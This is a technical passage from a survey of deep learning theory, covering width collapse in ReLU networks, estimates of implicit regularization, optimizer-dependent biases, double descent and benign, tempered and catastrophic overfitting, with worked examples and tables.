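Liang and colleagues study the second case for regression with two-layer ReLU networks. Their theorem allows any set of distinct training inputs, while most earlier results of this kind needed special data. They train by SGD with weight decay and added random noise, then take the width to infinity, the training time to infinity and finally the noise to zero.

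In that limit, the incoming weights and biases of all the neurons lie along at most 2P − 1 directions, where P is the number of ways a flat boundary can divide the training inputs into two groups (including the division with everything on one side). Neurons along the same direction are redundant. For example, if one has twice the incoming weights and bias of another, its output is twice as large on every input, so a single neuron could replace both. An infinitely wide network therefore computes the same function as one with at most 2P − 1 neurons, which the paper calls effective width collapse. Liang and colleagues also prove that no two of these directions give the same pattern of positive, zero and negative totals on the training inputs.

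In an experiment with 1,000 hidden neurons and two inputs, the neurons lined up along a few directions. More generally, the researchers report that neurons often split into a group that lines up and a group near zero that contributes almost nothing.

The bound does not depend on width, so in this setting adding neurons does not make the learned function more complex. But the bound grows very fast with the amount of data. For ten training points, it is 19 if the points lie on a line and 91 if they are in general position on a plane. For 1,000 points with ten inputs each, it is about 5 × 10²³, far more neurons than any network has, and the researchers say such a bound cannot explain good performance on new data. The proof also assumes that the distribution of neurons converges as the noise vanishes, which has not been proved. It also requires weight decay, which is an explicit penalty, so the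 result is only partly about implicit regularization.

At any fixed positive noise level, the proof shows that the final distribution of neurons is unique and does not depend on the starting weights, so two infinitely wide networks would learn the same function. That function may not be the one we want. Suppose there are two training points, with inputs −10 and 10, and both have the answer 2. A flat line fits them, but by the theorem the learned function can bend only at −0.1 and 0.1. By symmetry both bends are equally strong, so the function is a V whose value at 0 is 2/101 of its value at the training points. If weight decay is weak enough to allow a close fit, the prediction at 0 is about 0.04. Weight decay favors the V because a neuron that uses the large input needs smaller weights to output 2 than one that relies on its bias.

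### Measuring the bias in trained networks

Most of these theorems describe two-layer networks or infinite training. In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to measure the bias of an actual training run. They suppose that the final weights minimize the training loss plus an unknown penalty. At such a minimum, the gradient of the penalty cancels the gradient of the loss. They can compute the loss gradient, so they choose a family of penalties and find the member whose gradient comes closest to canceling it.

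For example, suppose a model has one weight w and loss ½(w − 5)², and training stops early at w = 4. The loss gradient there is −1. A penalty of ½λw² has gradient 4λ at that point, so the two gradients cancel when λ = 0.25. Minimizing the loss with this penalty gives w = 4. To check an estimate in a real network, the team can remove the training feature under study, retrain with the estimated penalty and compare the result with the original network. They report that the method recovers known penalties, reproduces the quadratic penalty that theory predicts for early stopping, and estimates how strongly dropout acts like a penalty on squared weights in deep networks.

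The method needs a nonzero loss gradient. At an exact fit the gradient is zero, so the final weights give the method no information about why training reached that fit rather than another. A second version measures how each update differs from the full gradient, but plain gradient descent on the full dataset follows that gradient exactly. Neither version would detect gradient descent's bias toward the minimum-norm solution. They measure the effects of early stopping, dropout or random batches, which are only part of what determines which exact fit training reaches.

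### How the optimizer changes the bias

Gradient descent belongs to a family of methods called steepest descent. Each method takes the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps of a given size, but they measure size with different norms. *Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Vardi and Kempe, 2025) extends Lyu and Li's theorem to this family in the gradient-flow limit. Each method approaches a stationary point of a margin problem defined by its own norm instead of the usual Euclidean one. Changing the optimizer therefore changes which solutions are stationary, even if the architecture stays the same, at any width.

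Muon, an optimizer for training large models, measures a step by its largest singular value. It sets all the nonzero singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to 1, which discards the information about which patterns are strong. Jacobs and Burkholz show that in the simplified factorization above, full-batch Muon without momentum makes every singular value grow at the rate √θ until it reaches its target. This removes the simplicity bias that came from learning strong patterns first.

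They also show that random batches can restore the ordering. Suppose the true gradient for a pattern is 0.1 and the batch noise has a standard deviation of 1. The noisy gradient has the right sign about 54 percent of the time, so the average sign is 0.08. For a true gradient of 0.2, the average sign is 0.16, so the average update is again nearly proportional to the gradient. The table shows what their equations give for the earlier example, with targets of 4 and 1 and a starting value of 0.001.

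| Training method | Weaker pattern's progress when the stronger reaches 99 percent |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent, one layer | 99 percent |
| Gradient descent, two layers | 2.4 percent |
| Full-batch Muon, two layers | 100 percent |
| Muon with strong batch noise, two layers | 83 percent |

With two layers, the noise restores only a weak ordering. The ordering gets stronger as the number of layers grows, approaching the 2.4 percent of two-layer gradient descent. The equations assume that the noise is equally strong in all directions and shrinks with the loss. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that this assumption may be why simulated small-batch training shows longer delays between patterns than the equations predict.

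Their experiments with larger networks measure effective rank, a count of the patterns that contribute substantially to a weight matrix. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, smaller batches gave lower effective rank at every learning rate they tried, and larger batches tended to reduce validation accuracy. The effective rank of the attention interaction, the matrix that determines which parts of an image the network relates to each other, was about 42 percent higher at the largest batch size than at the smallest. The effect was far smaller in a language model with 162 million parameters, where quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by 0.6 percent, from 42,928 to 43,182, and by only 0.3 percent when the learning rate rose in proportion.

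## Double descent: why test error can fall again as models grow

Belkin and colleagues extended the classical U-shaped curve of test error past the interpolation threshold, the smallest model size that allows an exact fit to the training data. In their experiments, test error peaked near the threshold and then fell again, usually below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent, though Wilson traces reports of it to at least 1989.

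The pattern has three versions. In the model-wise version, the model grows while the data and the training method stay the same. In the epoch-wise version, the test error of one large model falls, rises and falls again as it trains for more epochs (passes through the data). In the sample-wise version, the model stays the same and the training set grows. Test error peaks when the model can only just fit all the examples, so adding data can make predictions worse.

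### Where the peaks fell

Belkin and colleagues fitted random Fourier feature models to 10,000 MNIST digits, using the minimum-norm solution whenever an exact fit existed. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, one per example, where the model could not classify new digits. With more features, test error fell below that of the best small model. They found the same pattern with speech, text and other image data.

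They also trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 digits, using squared loss. Each network had ten outputs, so an exact fit meant matching 40,000 numbers, and test error peaked near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units. Networks below this threshold started from the trained weights of a smaller network, while those above it started from random weights. This difference could have distorted the curve, but double descent was still visible, with noisier results, when every network started from random weights.

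Matching every output exactly is harder than getting every class right. Neyshabur and colleagues' networks classified 50,000 digits correctly with about 3,500 weights, so no fixed ratio of parameters to examples locates the threshold. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) therefore define a training procedure's "effective model complexity" as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, close to zero training error. This number depends on the architecture, the labels and the length of training. They hypothesize that raising it lowers test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise test error only when the two are about equal. They don't formally define "well below" or "well above", which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

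Their experiments used ResNet18, five-layer convolutional networks, and transformers for translation. ResNet18 is an 18-layer image network with shortcut connections between layers, which they trained for 4,000 epochs at many widths. To add label noise, they gave each training image a random wrong label with a set probability. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network | Data | Label noise | Peak as the model grows | Peak as training continues |
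|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | None | No, only a plateau | No |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 10, 15 or 20 percent | Yes | Yes |
| Five-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | None | With Adam but not with SGD | Not with SGD |
| Five-layer convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 10 or 20 percent | Yes | Yes |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | None | Yes | No |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 10 or 20 percent | Yes | Yes |
| Five-layer convolutional | CIFAR-100 | None | Yes | No |
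| Transformer | German–English and English–French sentences | None | Yes | No |

Test error peaked at the model sizes where training error first got close to zero. Label noise, data augmentation and extra examples all make an exact fit harder, and all moved the peak towards larger models. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent label noise, *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) puts this threshold at a width of 15 channels in the first layer, compared with 64 in a standard ResNet18.

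Extra training examples move the peak in test error, so they can hurt a model that ends up closer to it. Some of the transformers had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 examples than after training on 4,000. Convolutional networks in a certain range of sizes did not improve with four times as much data.

Other teams have found the peak less reliably. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), two-layer networks trained on 4,000 MNIST digits showed a peak with 10 or 20 percent label noise, but not with clean labels. Belkin and colleagues had found a peak with the same number of digits and report no added noise, so the details of training must matter too. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) followed Nakkiran and colleagues' setup for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and found a peak in test loss, but found one in test error only after 20 percent of the labels were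 corrupted. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) concludes that a peak at the threshold is "not a universal characteristic of deep learning".

Nakkiran and colleagues do not think noise is essential to the peak in test error. If someone scrambled the labels by a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn, the labels would contain no randomness, but the network would behave as if they did. On this view, the peak appears whenever the model has to fit something it cannot represent naturally.

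### Why error peaks at the threshold

Linear regression shows how this happens. Suppose the true answer always equals the first feature, and the two training examples have features (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). Both answers should be 1, but noise makes the second one 1.2. With two weights and two examples, only w = (1, 2) fits the data exactly. The inputs differ by 0.1 in the second feature, so that feature needs a weight of 2 to account for the error of 0.2. For the new input (0, 1), the model predicts 2 instead of 0.

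If we add a third feature, with value 1 in the first example and −1 in the second, the minimum-norm solution is about (1.10, 0.06, −0.10). The model still fits both answers exactly, but it predicts only 0.06 for the new input (0, 1, 0). The third feature differs so much between the two examples that a small weight on it can fit most of the noise.

For the general case, let X be the matrix whose n rows are the training inputs, with one column for each of the p features. The minimum-norm solution is

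w = Σ (uᵢ·y / σᵢ) vᵢ,

where y contains the training answers, uᵢ is a pattern of answers across the examples, vᵢ is the direction in weight space that produces this pattern, and σᵢ is the matching singular value. Noise in y gets divided by σᵢ. If a singular value is tiny, fitting even a little noise takes a huge weight. In the example, the third feature raised the smaller singular value from 0.07 to 1.41.

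When the features are independent with variance one and the matrix is large, its smallest singular value is close to the difference between √p and √n, where p is the number of features and n the number of examples. With 100 examples, it is about 2.9 for 50 features, 0.5 for 110, 4.1 for 200 and 21.6 for 1,000. At the threshold of 100 features, it is typically around 0.1. One unit of noise in the worst direction can therefore add a weight of about 10 with 100 features, but only about 0.05 with 1,000.

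Nakkiran and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in networks. A model that can barely fit the data has effectively only one way to fit it, and forcing it to match a few wrong labels ruins its predictions elsewhere. As evidence, they trained five ResNet18s at each width, each with its own random label noise, and combined their predictions by vote. This reduced test error most near the threshold, as we would expect if the extra errors there came from the particular noise in each training set.

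### The formula and its limit

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give exact curves for several regression models. In the simplest, the features are independent with mean zero and variance one, and each answer is a weighted sum of the features plus noise of variance s². The true weights have squared length r², which stays the same as features are added. The excess error is the average squared distance between the prediction for a new input and its noise-free answer. As n and p grow with a fixed ratio g = p/n, the excess error approaches

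s² · g/(1 − g) for g below 1,

r²(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) for g above 1.

The first term of the second line is the error from signal that the model misses. The training inputs fix only n of the p directions, so on average the solution misses a fraction 1 − 1/g of the squared length of the true weights. The other term comes from fitted noise and shrinks as the singular values grow. Below the threshold the model misses no signal, so all the excess error comes from noise. The table uses s² = 1.

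| Parameters per example, g | Missed signal, r² = 1 | Fitted noise | Excess error, r² = 1 | Excess error, r² = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.1 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 4.96 |

The formula also gives the sample-wise version, in which the number of features is fixed and the number of examples varies. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) studies this case. With 1,000 features and r² = 1, the excess error rises from 1.5 with 500 examples to 10.1 with 909, then falls to 1 with 2,000.

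Always predicting zero gives an excess error of r². In the r² = 1 column, the error falls towards this value, so the second descent ends at a model that is no better than one that ignores its input. When r² = 5, the model beats the zero prediction once g exceeds 1.25, and its error reaches a low of 3.47 at g = 1.81 before rising towards 5. In both columns, small models with far more examples than parameters have the lowest error.

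At 100 parameters per example with r² = 1, the average squared prediction on new inputs is about 0.02. With this much extra capacity, two models trained on separate samples would give almost the same answer to a new input, but only because both answers would be close to zero, which makes them useless as predictions. Each model would still fit its own training data perfectly, including the noise.

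The noise term measures how much predictions vary with the noise in the training answers. It does not measure variation between seeds, which is zero here because the minimum-norm solution does not depend on the seed.

In this example, every new feature is unrelated to the others, and the true weights are spread over more and more directions. Hastie and colleagues also study a case that may help explain why large models often do well in practice. In that case, a few hidden variables determine the answer, and each feature is a noisy measurement of them. Extra features then help the model estimate the hidden variables, much as averaging more thermometers gives a better estimate of the temperature. For natural choices of the settings, error falls steadily past the threshold and is lowest in the limit of infinitely many features per example.

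In an intermediate case, the true function depends on features that the model leaves out, so adding them supplies missing signal. Error can then be lowest past the threshold, but it eventually rises again as g increases. Whether a larger model is better therefore depends on how the new features relate to the true function.

### Are larger models simpler?

A common reading of double descent is that larger models find simpler functions. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, relies on this reading in his argument about deceptive AI systems. Belkin and colleagues use "simpler" to mean having a smaller norm. In their random-feature experiments, the norm and test error both peaked at the threshold and then fell.

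The regression model shows why a smaller norm is not enough. The next table gives the squared length of its solution and its excess error after adding a ridge regression penalty, which penalizes squared length. The best possible penalty, used here, adds (s²/r²) · p · |w|² to the sum of squared errors, with s² = 1 as before.

| Parameters per example, g | Squared length without a penalty, r² = 1 | Excess error with the best penalty, r² = 1 | Excess error with the best penalty, r² = 5 |
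|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 10.9 | 0.64 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.78 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 4.59 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.995 | 4.96 |

At g = 10, the squared length is about 90 percent lower than at g = 0.5, but the unpenalized excess error is nearly the same when r² = 1 and more than four times as high when r² = 5. The larger model's solution is shorter mainly because it has lost most of the signal.

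The penalty also removes the peak. Error then rises steadily with model size, so there is no second descent. So in this model, the second descent is a recovery from a peak that appears only when we fit the training data as closely as possible. It doesn't show that the large model has learned a better function than a well-regularized small one.

Hastie and colleagues prove that the best penalty beats the minimum-norm solution at every ratio g and every signal strength in this model, and that leave-one-out cross-validation finds a penalty that is equally good in the limit. When the model leaves out relevant features, the error under the best penalty is lowest near g = 1, where the error without a penalty is highest. But in the hidden-variable case, the best penalty shrinks to zero when there are many features per example, and the large model is both small in norm and accurate.

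Regularization has to be tuned to have this effect. Nakkiran and colleagues still found double descent in convolutional networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 with a fixed weight decay of 0.0005. When they varied a ResNet18's weight decay instead of its width, they saw a similar curve, with weaker decay corresponding to a larger model.

Early stopping usually removes the peak in networks too, because training ends before the network has fitted the noise. When Nakkiran and colleagues stopped each run at its best epoch, most of the model-wise peaks disappeared, and adding training data never raised test error. The exception was ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 without label noise, which kept its peak. They also warn against stopping as soon as test error starts to rise, since in some runs it later fell below its first minimum.

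*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent has little direct relevance to practice. Engineers commonly use early stopping and similar measures, and studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally show no peak in test error. The paper still credits double descent with making researchers reexamine their beliefs about deep learning.

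### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the double descent curve is misleading because its horizontal axis combines two ways of adding parameters. They reexamined Belkin and colleagues' experiments with decision trees, boosting and linear regression on random Fourier features, and left deep networks for future work.

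The trees are the clearest example. A decision tree sorts inputs into groups, called leaves, and gives one prediction per leaf. Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in a single tree. Once the tree fitted the data and could grow no further, they added more full-sized trees and averaged their predictions. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately on 10,000 MNIST digits. Error followed a U or leveled off as they added leaves with the number of trees fixed, and it fell and then leveled off as they added trees with the number of leaves fixed. When they switched earlier from adding leaves to adding trees, the peak moved or disappeared. They found the same with boosting, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors.

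No experimenter switches methods in linear regression, so the argument is less obvious there. Curth and colleagues prove that the minimum-norm solution gives the same predictions as a procedure with two steps:

1. Use the training inputs, without their answers, to combine the p features into n new ones that capture all the variation among those inputs.
2. Fit the answers with exactly n weights, one for each new feature.

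Up to the threshold, each extra feature adds a weight to fit. Past the threshold, the number of fitted weights stays at n, and extra features only improve the n combinations. By using fewer than n combinations, the researchers could move the peak, create several peaks, or produce a second descent in models that never fit the training data exactly.

They also propose a measure of how many parameters a model effectively uses on new inputs. In all of these models, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training answers. The measure is the sum of the squares of those weights, averaged over new inputs and multiplied by n, the number of training examples. A method that copies the nearest example's answer scores n, while one that averages the ten nearest scores n/10. When they plotted test error against this measure, the double descent curves became U-shaped.

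In the independent-feature model, the number of effective parameters is exactly n · g/(1 − g) below the threshold and n/(g − 1) above it. With 100 examples, that is 900 at g = 0.9, 1,000 at g = 1.1, 100 at g = 2 and 11 at g = 10. At r² = 5, models above the threshold have an excess error of 4.6 with 11 effective parameters, 3.5 with 124 and 10.5 with 1,000. Plotted against effective parameters, their error follows an ordinary U-shaped curve, with the largest models on the left side, where models underfit.

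Plotting error against this measure is somewhat circular, because the measure is the fitted-noise term, one component of the error, multiplied by n/s². The result still supports the researchers' main point that parameters added past the threshold do not make these models more complex in the classical sense. But the peak remains when error is plotted against the number of features, which is what an engineer chooses.

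### Wilson's account: a soft preference

Wilson agrees that double descent is compatible with older theory, and he applies this claim to deep networks too. He says we can avoid overfitting either by forbidding complicated functions or by allowing every function but preferring the simpler ones that fit the data. He calls the second approach a soft inductive bias.

His example is a polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with the power of x. If the data lie on a line, the penalty keeps a 15th-order polynomial close to that line, but the polynomial can still bend to fit data that don't. In his tests with three target functions and varying amounts of data, this model did as well as or better than both a second-order polynomial and a 15th-order one without the penalty.

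The polynomial has an explicit penalty that favors some solutions over others. In a network trained without one, something else must play that role. Wilson argues that below the threshold, the loss determines which weights training reaches. Above it, many settings of the weights have almost zero loss, so something else must determine which one training reaches. He argues that as parameters are added, flat solutions, whose loss barely rises when the weights change slightly, take up a growing share of the space and become easier to find. Their weights can be stored with less precision, so the network compresses into a smaller file, and the compression bounds from the first section then guarantee a lower error.

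To measure flatness, Wilson uses effective dimensionality,

Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α),

where each λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in one direction and α is a positive constant. A sharply curved direction counts as nearly 1 and a flat one as nearly 0. With α = 1, curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 give a total of about 1.5. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, effective dimensionality rose up to the threshold and then fell as the network got wider, as did the test loss.

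Curth and colleagues object that this measure does not fall past the threshold in linear regression. They are right about the independent-feature model, where n of the curvatures grow roughly in proportion to p and the total approaches n. But *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, the source of Wilson's measure, reports a linear example where the measure falls along with test error in the second descent. Wilson's own linear example uses features that are each a noisy copy of the answer, so every added feature is informative. Wilson also concedes that flatness depends on how we write the parameters, and that a flatter solution is not always better.

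His account is most useful for explaining why a preference for simple fits could get stronger as models grow. It leaves open whether networks reach good solutions because of how much space those solutions occupy or because the training procedure favors them.

### Smoothness and the state of the theory

Smoothness gives a more direct test of the idea that larger networks learn simpler functions, because we can measure it on the function itself. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* measures it by the size of the input Jacobian, or how fast a network's outputs change as its input changes. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent label noise, the Jacobian's size followed the same pattern as test error over training. In networks wider than the threshold, both fell, rose and fell again. In narrower networks, neither came down within 4,000 epochs.

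The researchers also measured how sharply networks of different widths respond across whole regions of inputs, which they created by repeatedly augmenting images. Even in the largest regions, made with seven successive augmentations, this sharpness showed double descent across widths, and wide networks were smoother than those near the threshold. However, the functions became considerably less smooth farther from the original images. The experiment did not test other kinds of input.

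By 2026, researchers understood the peak in linear models far better than the one in networks. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, compare the interpolation threshold to a phase transition, with the variance of the fitted model diverging at the critical point as it does in the regression formula at g = 1. They call the theory of how large networks learn and generalize incomplete, and name the effects of finite width and finite data as the main frontier.

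The regression results apply most directly to networks in lazy training. Hastie and colleagues caution that learning the features could significantly change how an exact fit behaves. Similarly, Zhao (2026) writes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that lazy-training theorems may explain why a wide network reaches a low loss without explaining how it learns features.

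## Benign overfitting: when fitting noise does no harm

Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy training data exactly and its test error still approaches the best possible as the number of examples grows. The best possible error is above zero, because no model can predict the noise in new answers. Benign overfitting differs from double descent, which describes the shape of the error curve as a model grows rather than how low the error is once the fit is exact. When r² = 1, the regression model with independent features showed double descent but not benign overfitting, since its error ended no lower than that of always predicting zero.

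Fitting noise can be harmless if it changes the predictions almost nowhere except at the training inputs. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, split a model that does this into a simple part, which predicts well, and a spiky part, which makes the model match each noisy training answer. One of their examples is a weighted average of the training answers in which an example's weight grows without limit as the new input approaches it. Suppose the weight is one over the squared distance, one training answer is too high by 1, and 100 accurate examples lie at distance 1 from the new input. The inaccurate example then raises the prediction by 0.99 at a distance of 0.01, by 0.5 at 0.1, and by 0.01 at 1.

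### Hiding noise in weak directions

In linear regression, the spiky part uses weak directions, along which the inputs vary little. Suppose a model has a few informative features and m weak ones, which are independent with mean zero and variance v, and suppose m is much larger than the number of examples n. The cost of fitting noise then works out as follows:

1. The weak features of one training example have a squared length of about mv, and those of different examples are nearly perpendicular.
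2. To raise the prediction on one example by 1, the minimum-norm solution adds that example's weak features, divided by mv, to the weights. This addition has squared length 1/(mv) and barely affects the other training predictions.
3. A new input's weak features are unrelated to the example's, so the addition changes the new prediction by a mean square of v × 1/(mv) = 1/m.
4. If every training answer contains noise of variance s², the total error from fitting it is about s²n/m.

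Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, proved a general version for directions of unequal variance. Let λ₁, λ₂ and so on be the variances of the inputs along uncorrelated directions, from largest to smallest. These are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. The theorem uses two effective ranks for the directions after the first k:

rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁,

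Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …).

Both effective ranks equal the number of remaining directions when those directions have equal variances, and are smaller otherwise. For the infinite sequence of variances 1, ½, ¼, and so on, r₀ is 2 and R₀ is 3.

The cut-off k* is the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant above 1 that the theorem leaves unspecified. Directions up to the cut-off count as strong and the rest form the tail. If k* is a small enough fraction of n, noise adds an expected excess error of

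s² (k*/n + n/R),

up to constant factors, where R is the second effective rank of the tail. The first term is the usual cost of estimating k* weights from n examples, and the second is the n/m of the calculation above. If k* is too large a fraction of n, or no cut-off exists, the excess error is at least a fixed fraction of s². The proof assumes that each input is a linear transformation of independent components with light-tailed distributions, though Shang (2021), in *Benign overfitting without concentration*, gives a sufficient condition that also covers heavy-tailed inputs.

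Suppose there are 1,000 examples, 10 strong directions of variance 1, and a tail of directions that all have the same small variance. With 1,000,000 features, the expression in brackets is 10/1,000 + 1,000/999,990, or about 0.011. With 2,000 features, it is 10/1,000 + 1,000/1,990, or about 0.51. The smaller model's tail has a first effective rank of only 1,990, so the cut-off falls at 10 only if b is at most 1.99. For a larger b there is no cut-off, and the theorem gives only the lower bound. A more precise approximation, which *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) uses for kernel methods, gives 0.011 for the larger model and 1.01 for the smaller one.

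Overfitting can be benign even if training does not find the exact minimum-norm solution. For Gaussian inputs, Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, bound the test error of every exact fit whose norm is within a given limit, and the bound grows with the square of that limit. When the minimum-norm fit is benign, an exact fit whose norm is 1 percent larger has an excess error of at most about 2 percent of the noise variance. The predictions of two models with excess error e differ by at most 4e in mean square on new inputs, so all exact fits this close to the minimum norm roughly agree on typical inputs.

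### The tail as a hidden penalty

The tail also affects how well the model learns the signal. Call the total variance of the tail T, so that T = mv in the example above. If the weights on the strong features leave an error eᵢ on training example i, the weak features must make up the difference, which takes weights of squared length eᵢ²/T. The minimum-norm solution therefore minimizes, approximately,

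|w_strong|² + (e₁² + … + eₙ²)/T.

Multiplying by T gives the sum of squared errors plus T|w_strong|², which is ridge regression on the strong features alone. The simple part of the large model is therefore nearly the same as a small, regularized model that does not fit the data exactly. *Benign overfitting in ridge regression* (Tsigler and Bartlett, 2020) gives bounds in which an explicit ridge penalty and the tail's total variance are added together. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin call the tail's regularizing effect self-induced regularization. It comes from the covariance of the data, whereas implicit regularization leads gradient descent to the minimum-norm solution.

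Like any ridge penalty, the tail shrinks the weights on the strong features. With 1,000 examples and strong directions of variance 1, each weight shrinks to about 1,000/(1,000 + T) of its original size. The table applies this to the model with a million features. It shows missed signal as a share of the signal's variance and fitted noise as a share of the noise variance.

| Variance of each weak feature | Total tail variance T | Surviving fraction of the strong weights | Missed signal | Fitted noise |
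|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.011 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.001 |

All three models have the same number of parameters and examples. Fitting noise adds the least test error in the last one, but that model has lost nearly all of the signal. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting* (2023) shows more generally that an exact fit can be nearly as good as the best-tuned ridge model, whether or not that ridge model can learn the target.

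Benign overfitting in this setting therefore requires many more weak directions than examples, but whether it occurs also depends on the covariance of the data. The tail must be long and even enough to spread out the noise, yet small enough in total not to distort the signal. If the covariance is fixed and has infinitely many directions, few patterns of variance meet both conditions. Bartlett and colleagues show that variances of the form 1/(kᵃ (ln(k+1))ᶜ) do so only when a is 1 and c is greater than 1. The conditions are much easier to meet when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples, n. A small, equal amount of variance in every direction is then enough, provided its total is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

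When the tail shrinks the signal too much, a negative ridge penalty can cancel part of the shrinkage. Tsigler and Bartlett show that this can help when the variances drop sharply and then level off, and the signal is strong compared with the noise.

Even when the answers contain no noise, an exact fit can be the wrong goal. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies an idealized problem with one informative direction of variance 100 and 50,000 weak directions of variance 1. Test error is scaled so that always predicting zero scores 1. With 500 examples, the minimum-norm exact fit keeps half of the correct weight and scores 0.2525. A different combination of the training inputs scores about the same with only 15 examples, but it predicts about 26 on each of those examples, where the correct answer is 1. It has to overshoot this far because the weak features make up most of each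 training input and reappear in full only when the model is given that same input again. One pass of SGD with a suitably large step size also reaches low test error in this regime.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Mallinar and colleagues classify learning methods by the value their test error approaches as the number of training examples grows. They argue that ordinary networks fitted to noisy data usually fall between success and failure.

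| Type | Limit of the test error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The best possible | Kernel regression with a ridge penalty |
| Tempered | Worse than the best possible, but finite in regression and better than guessing in classification | Copying the nearest training example's answer; the Laplace kernel without a penalty |
| Catastrophic | Infinite in regression, no better than guessing in classification | The Gaussian kernel without a penalty; regression at the interpolation threshold |

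Kernel regression is linear regression on a fixed and often infinite set of features, so its behavior again depends on how quickly their variances fall. With no ridge penalty, if the variance of the i-th direction is i⁻ᵃ with a above 1, the test error approaches a·s², of which s² is unavoidable. For the Laplace kernel on d-dimensional inputs, a is 1 + 1/d, so the excess error is s² in one dimension and s²/10 in ten. The variances for the tangent kernel of a ReLU network fall at the same rate when the inputs lie on a sphere. Overfitting by a very wide ReLU network in lazy training should therefore be tempered, and closer to benign when the inputs have many dimensions. Overfitting is catastrophic when the variances fall much faster than any power, as they do for the Gaussian kernel. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics that nobody had made fully rigorous, but simulations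 matched it closely.

These results are compatible with the theorem on effective ranks. Most proofs of benign overfitting let the number of dimensions grow with the number of examples. Mallinar and colleagues keep the task fixed and add examples, which is closer to what happens when an engineer collects more data.

Researchers flipped a share of the training labels, trained networks until they fit the labels exactly, and counted mistakes on correctly labeled test images. One task was to separate the animals in CIFAR-10 from the vehicles, using Wide ResNets, which have extra channels. Test error rose with the share of flipped labels, and adding training examples did not remove the increase. In classification, the plots of test error against the share of flipped labels approached straight lines with a slope of about one, so flipping 10 percent of the labels led to mistakes on roughly 10 percent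 of the test images. The ten-class version also showed tempered overfitting, in which fitting noise does limited harm. Even when the correct label was the same for every input, a three-layer network trained to fit slightly noisy labels exactly did not learn this constant.

Wide ResNets trained to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart in photographs of house numbers approached zero test error despite considerable label noise, as long as training stopped at the best point. When they were trained to fit the same data exactly, their overfitting was tempered. In a small regression experiment, a single network reached nearly the best possible test error early in training, then got worse as its training error fell below the noise level.

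So the networks in these experiments could learn well from noisy data, but fitting that data exactly did harm. The datasets were of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether networks overfit benignly on other tasks.

### Other norms and proofs for networks

The theorem on effective ranks concerns the ordinary norm, but other optimizers can favor other norms. In some settings, Adam reaches the exact fit whose largest absolute weight is smallest. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) extends the theory to the p-norms, which are calculated by adding up the p-th powers of the absolute weights and taking the p-th root. The ordinary norm has p = 2, and the largest absolute weight is the limit as p goes to infinity.

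They prove that benign overfitting can occur for every p above 1, under assumptions that include light-tailed inputs with independent features. In the simplest version of their result, the target depends only on a small set of strong features, and all the weak features have equal variance. With 1,000 examples and a million weak features, the condition for p = 2 requires each weak feature's variance to be far below 0.001. The corresponding condition for the largest absolute weight requires it to be far below 0.000000001, so the same data can satisfy the condition for one optimizer and not for another. These conditions are sufficient but not shown to be necessary, so overfitting may still be harmless on data that fail them.

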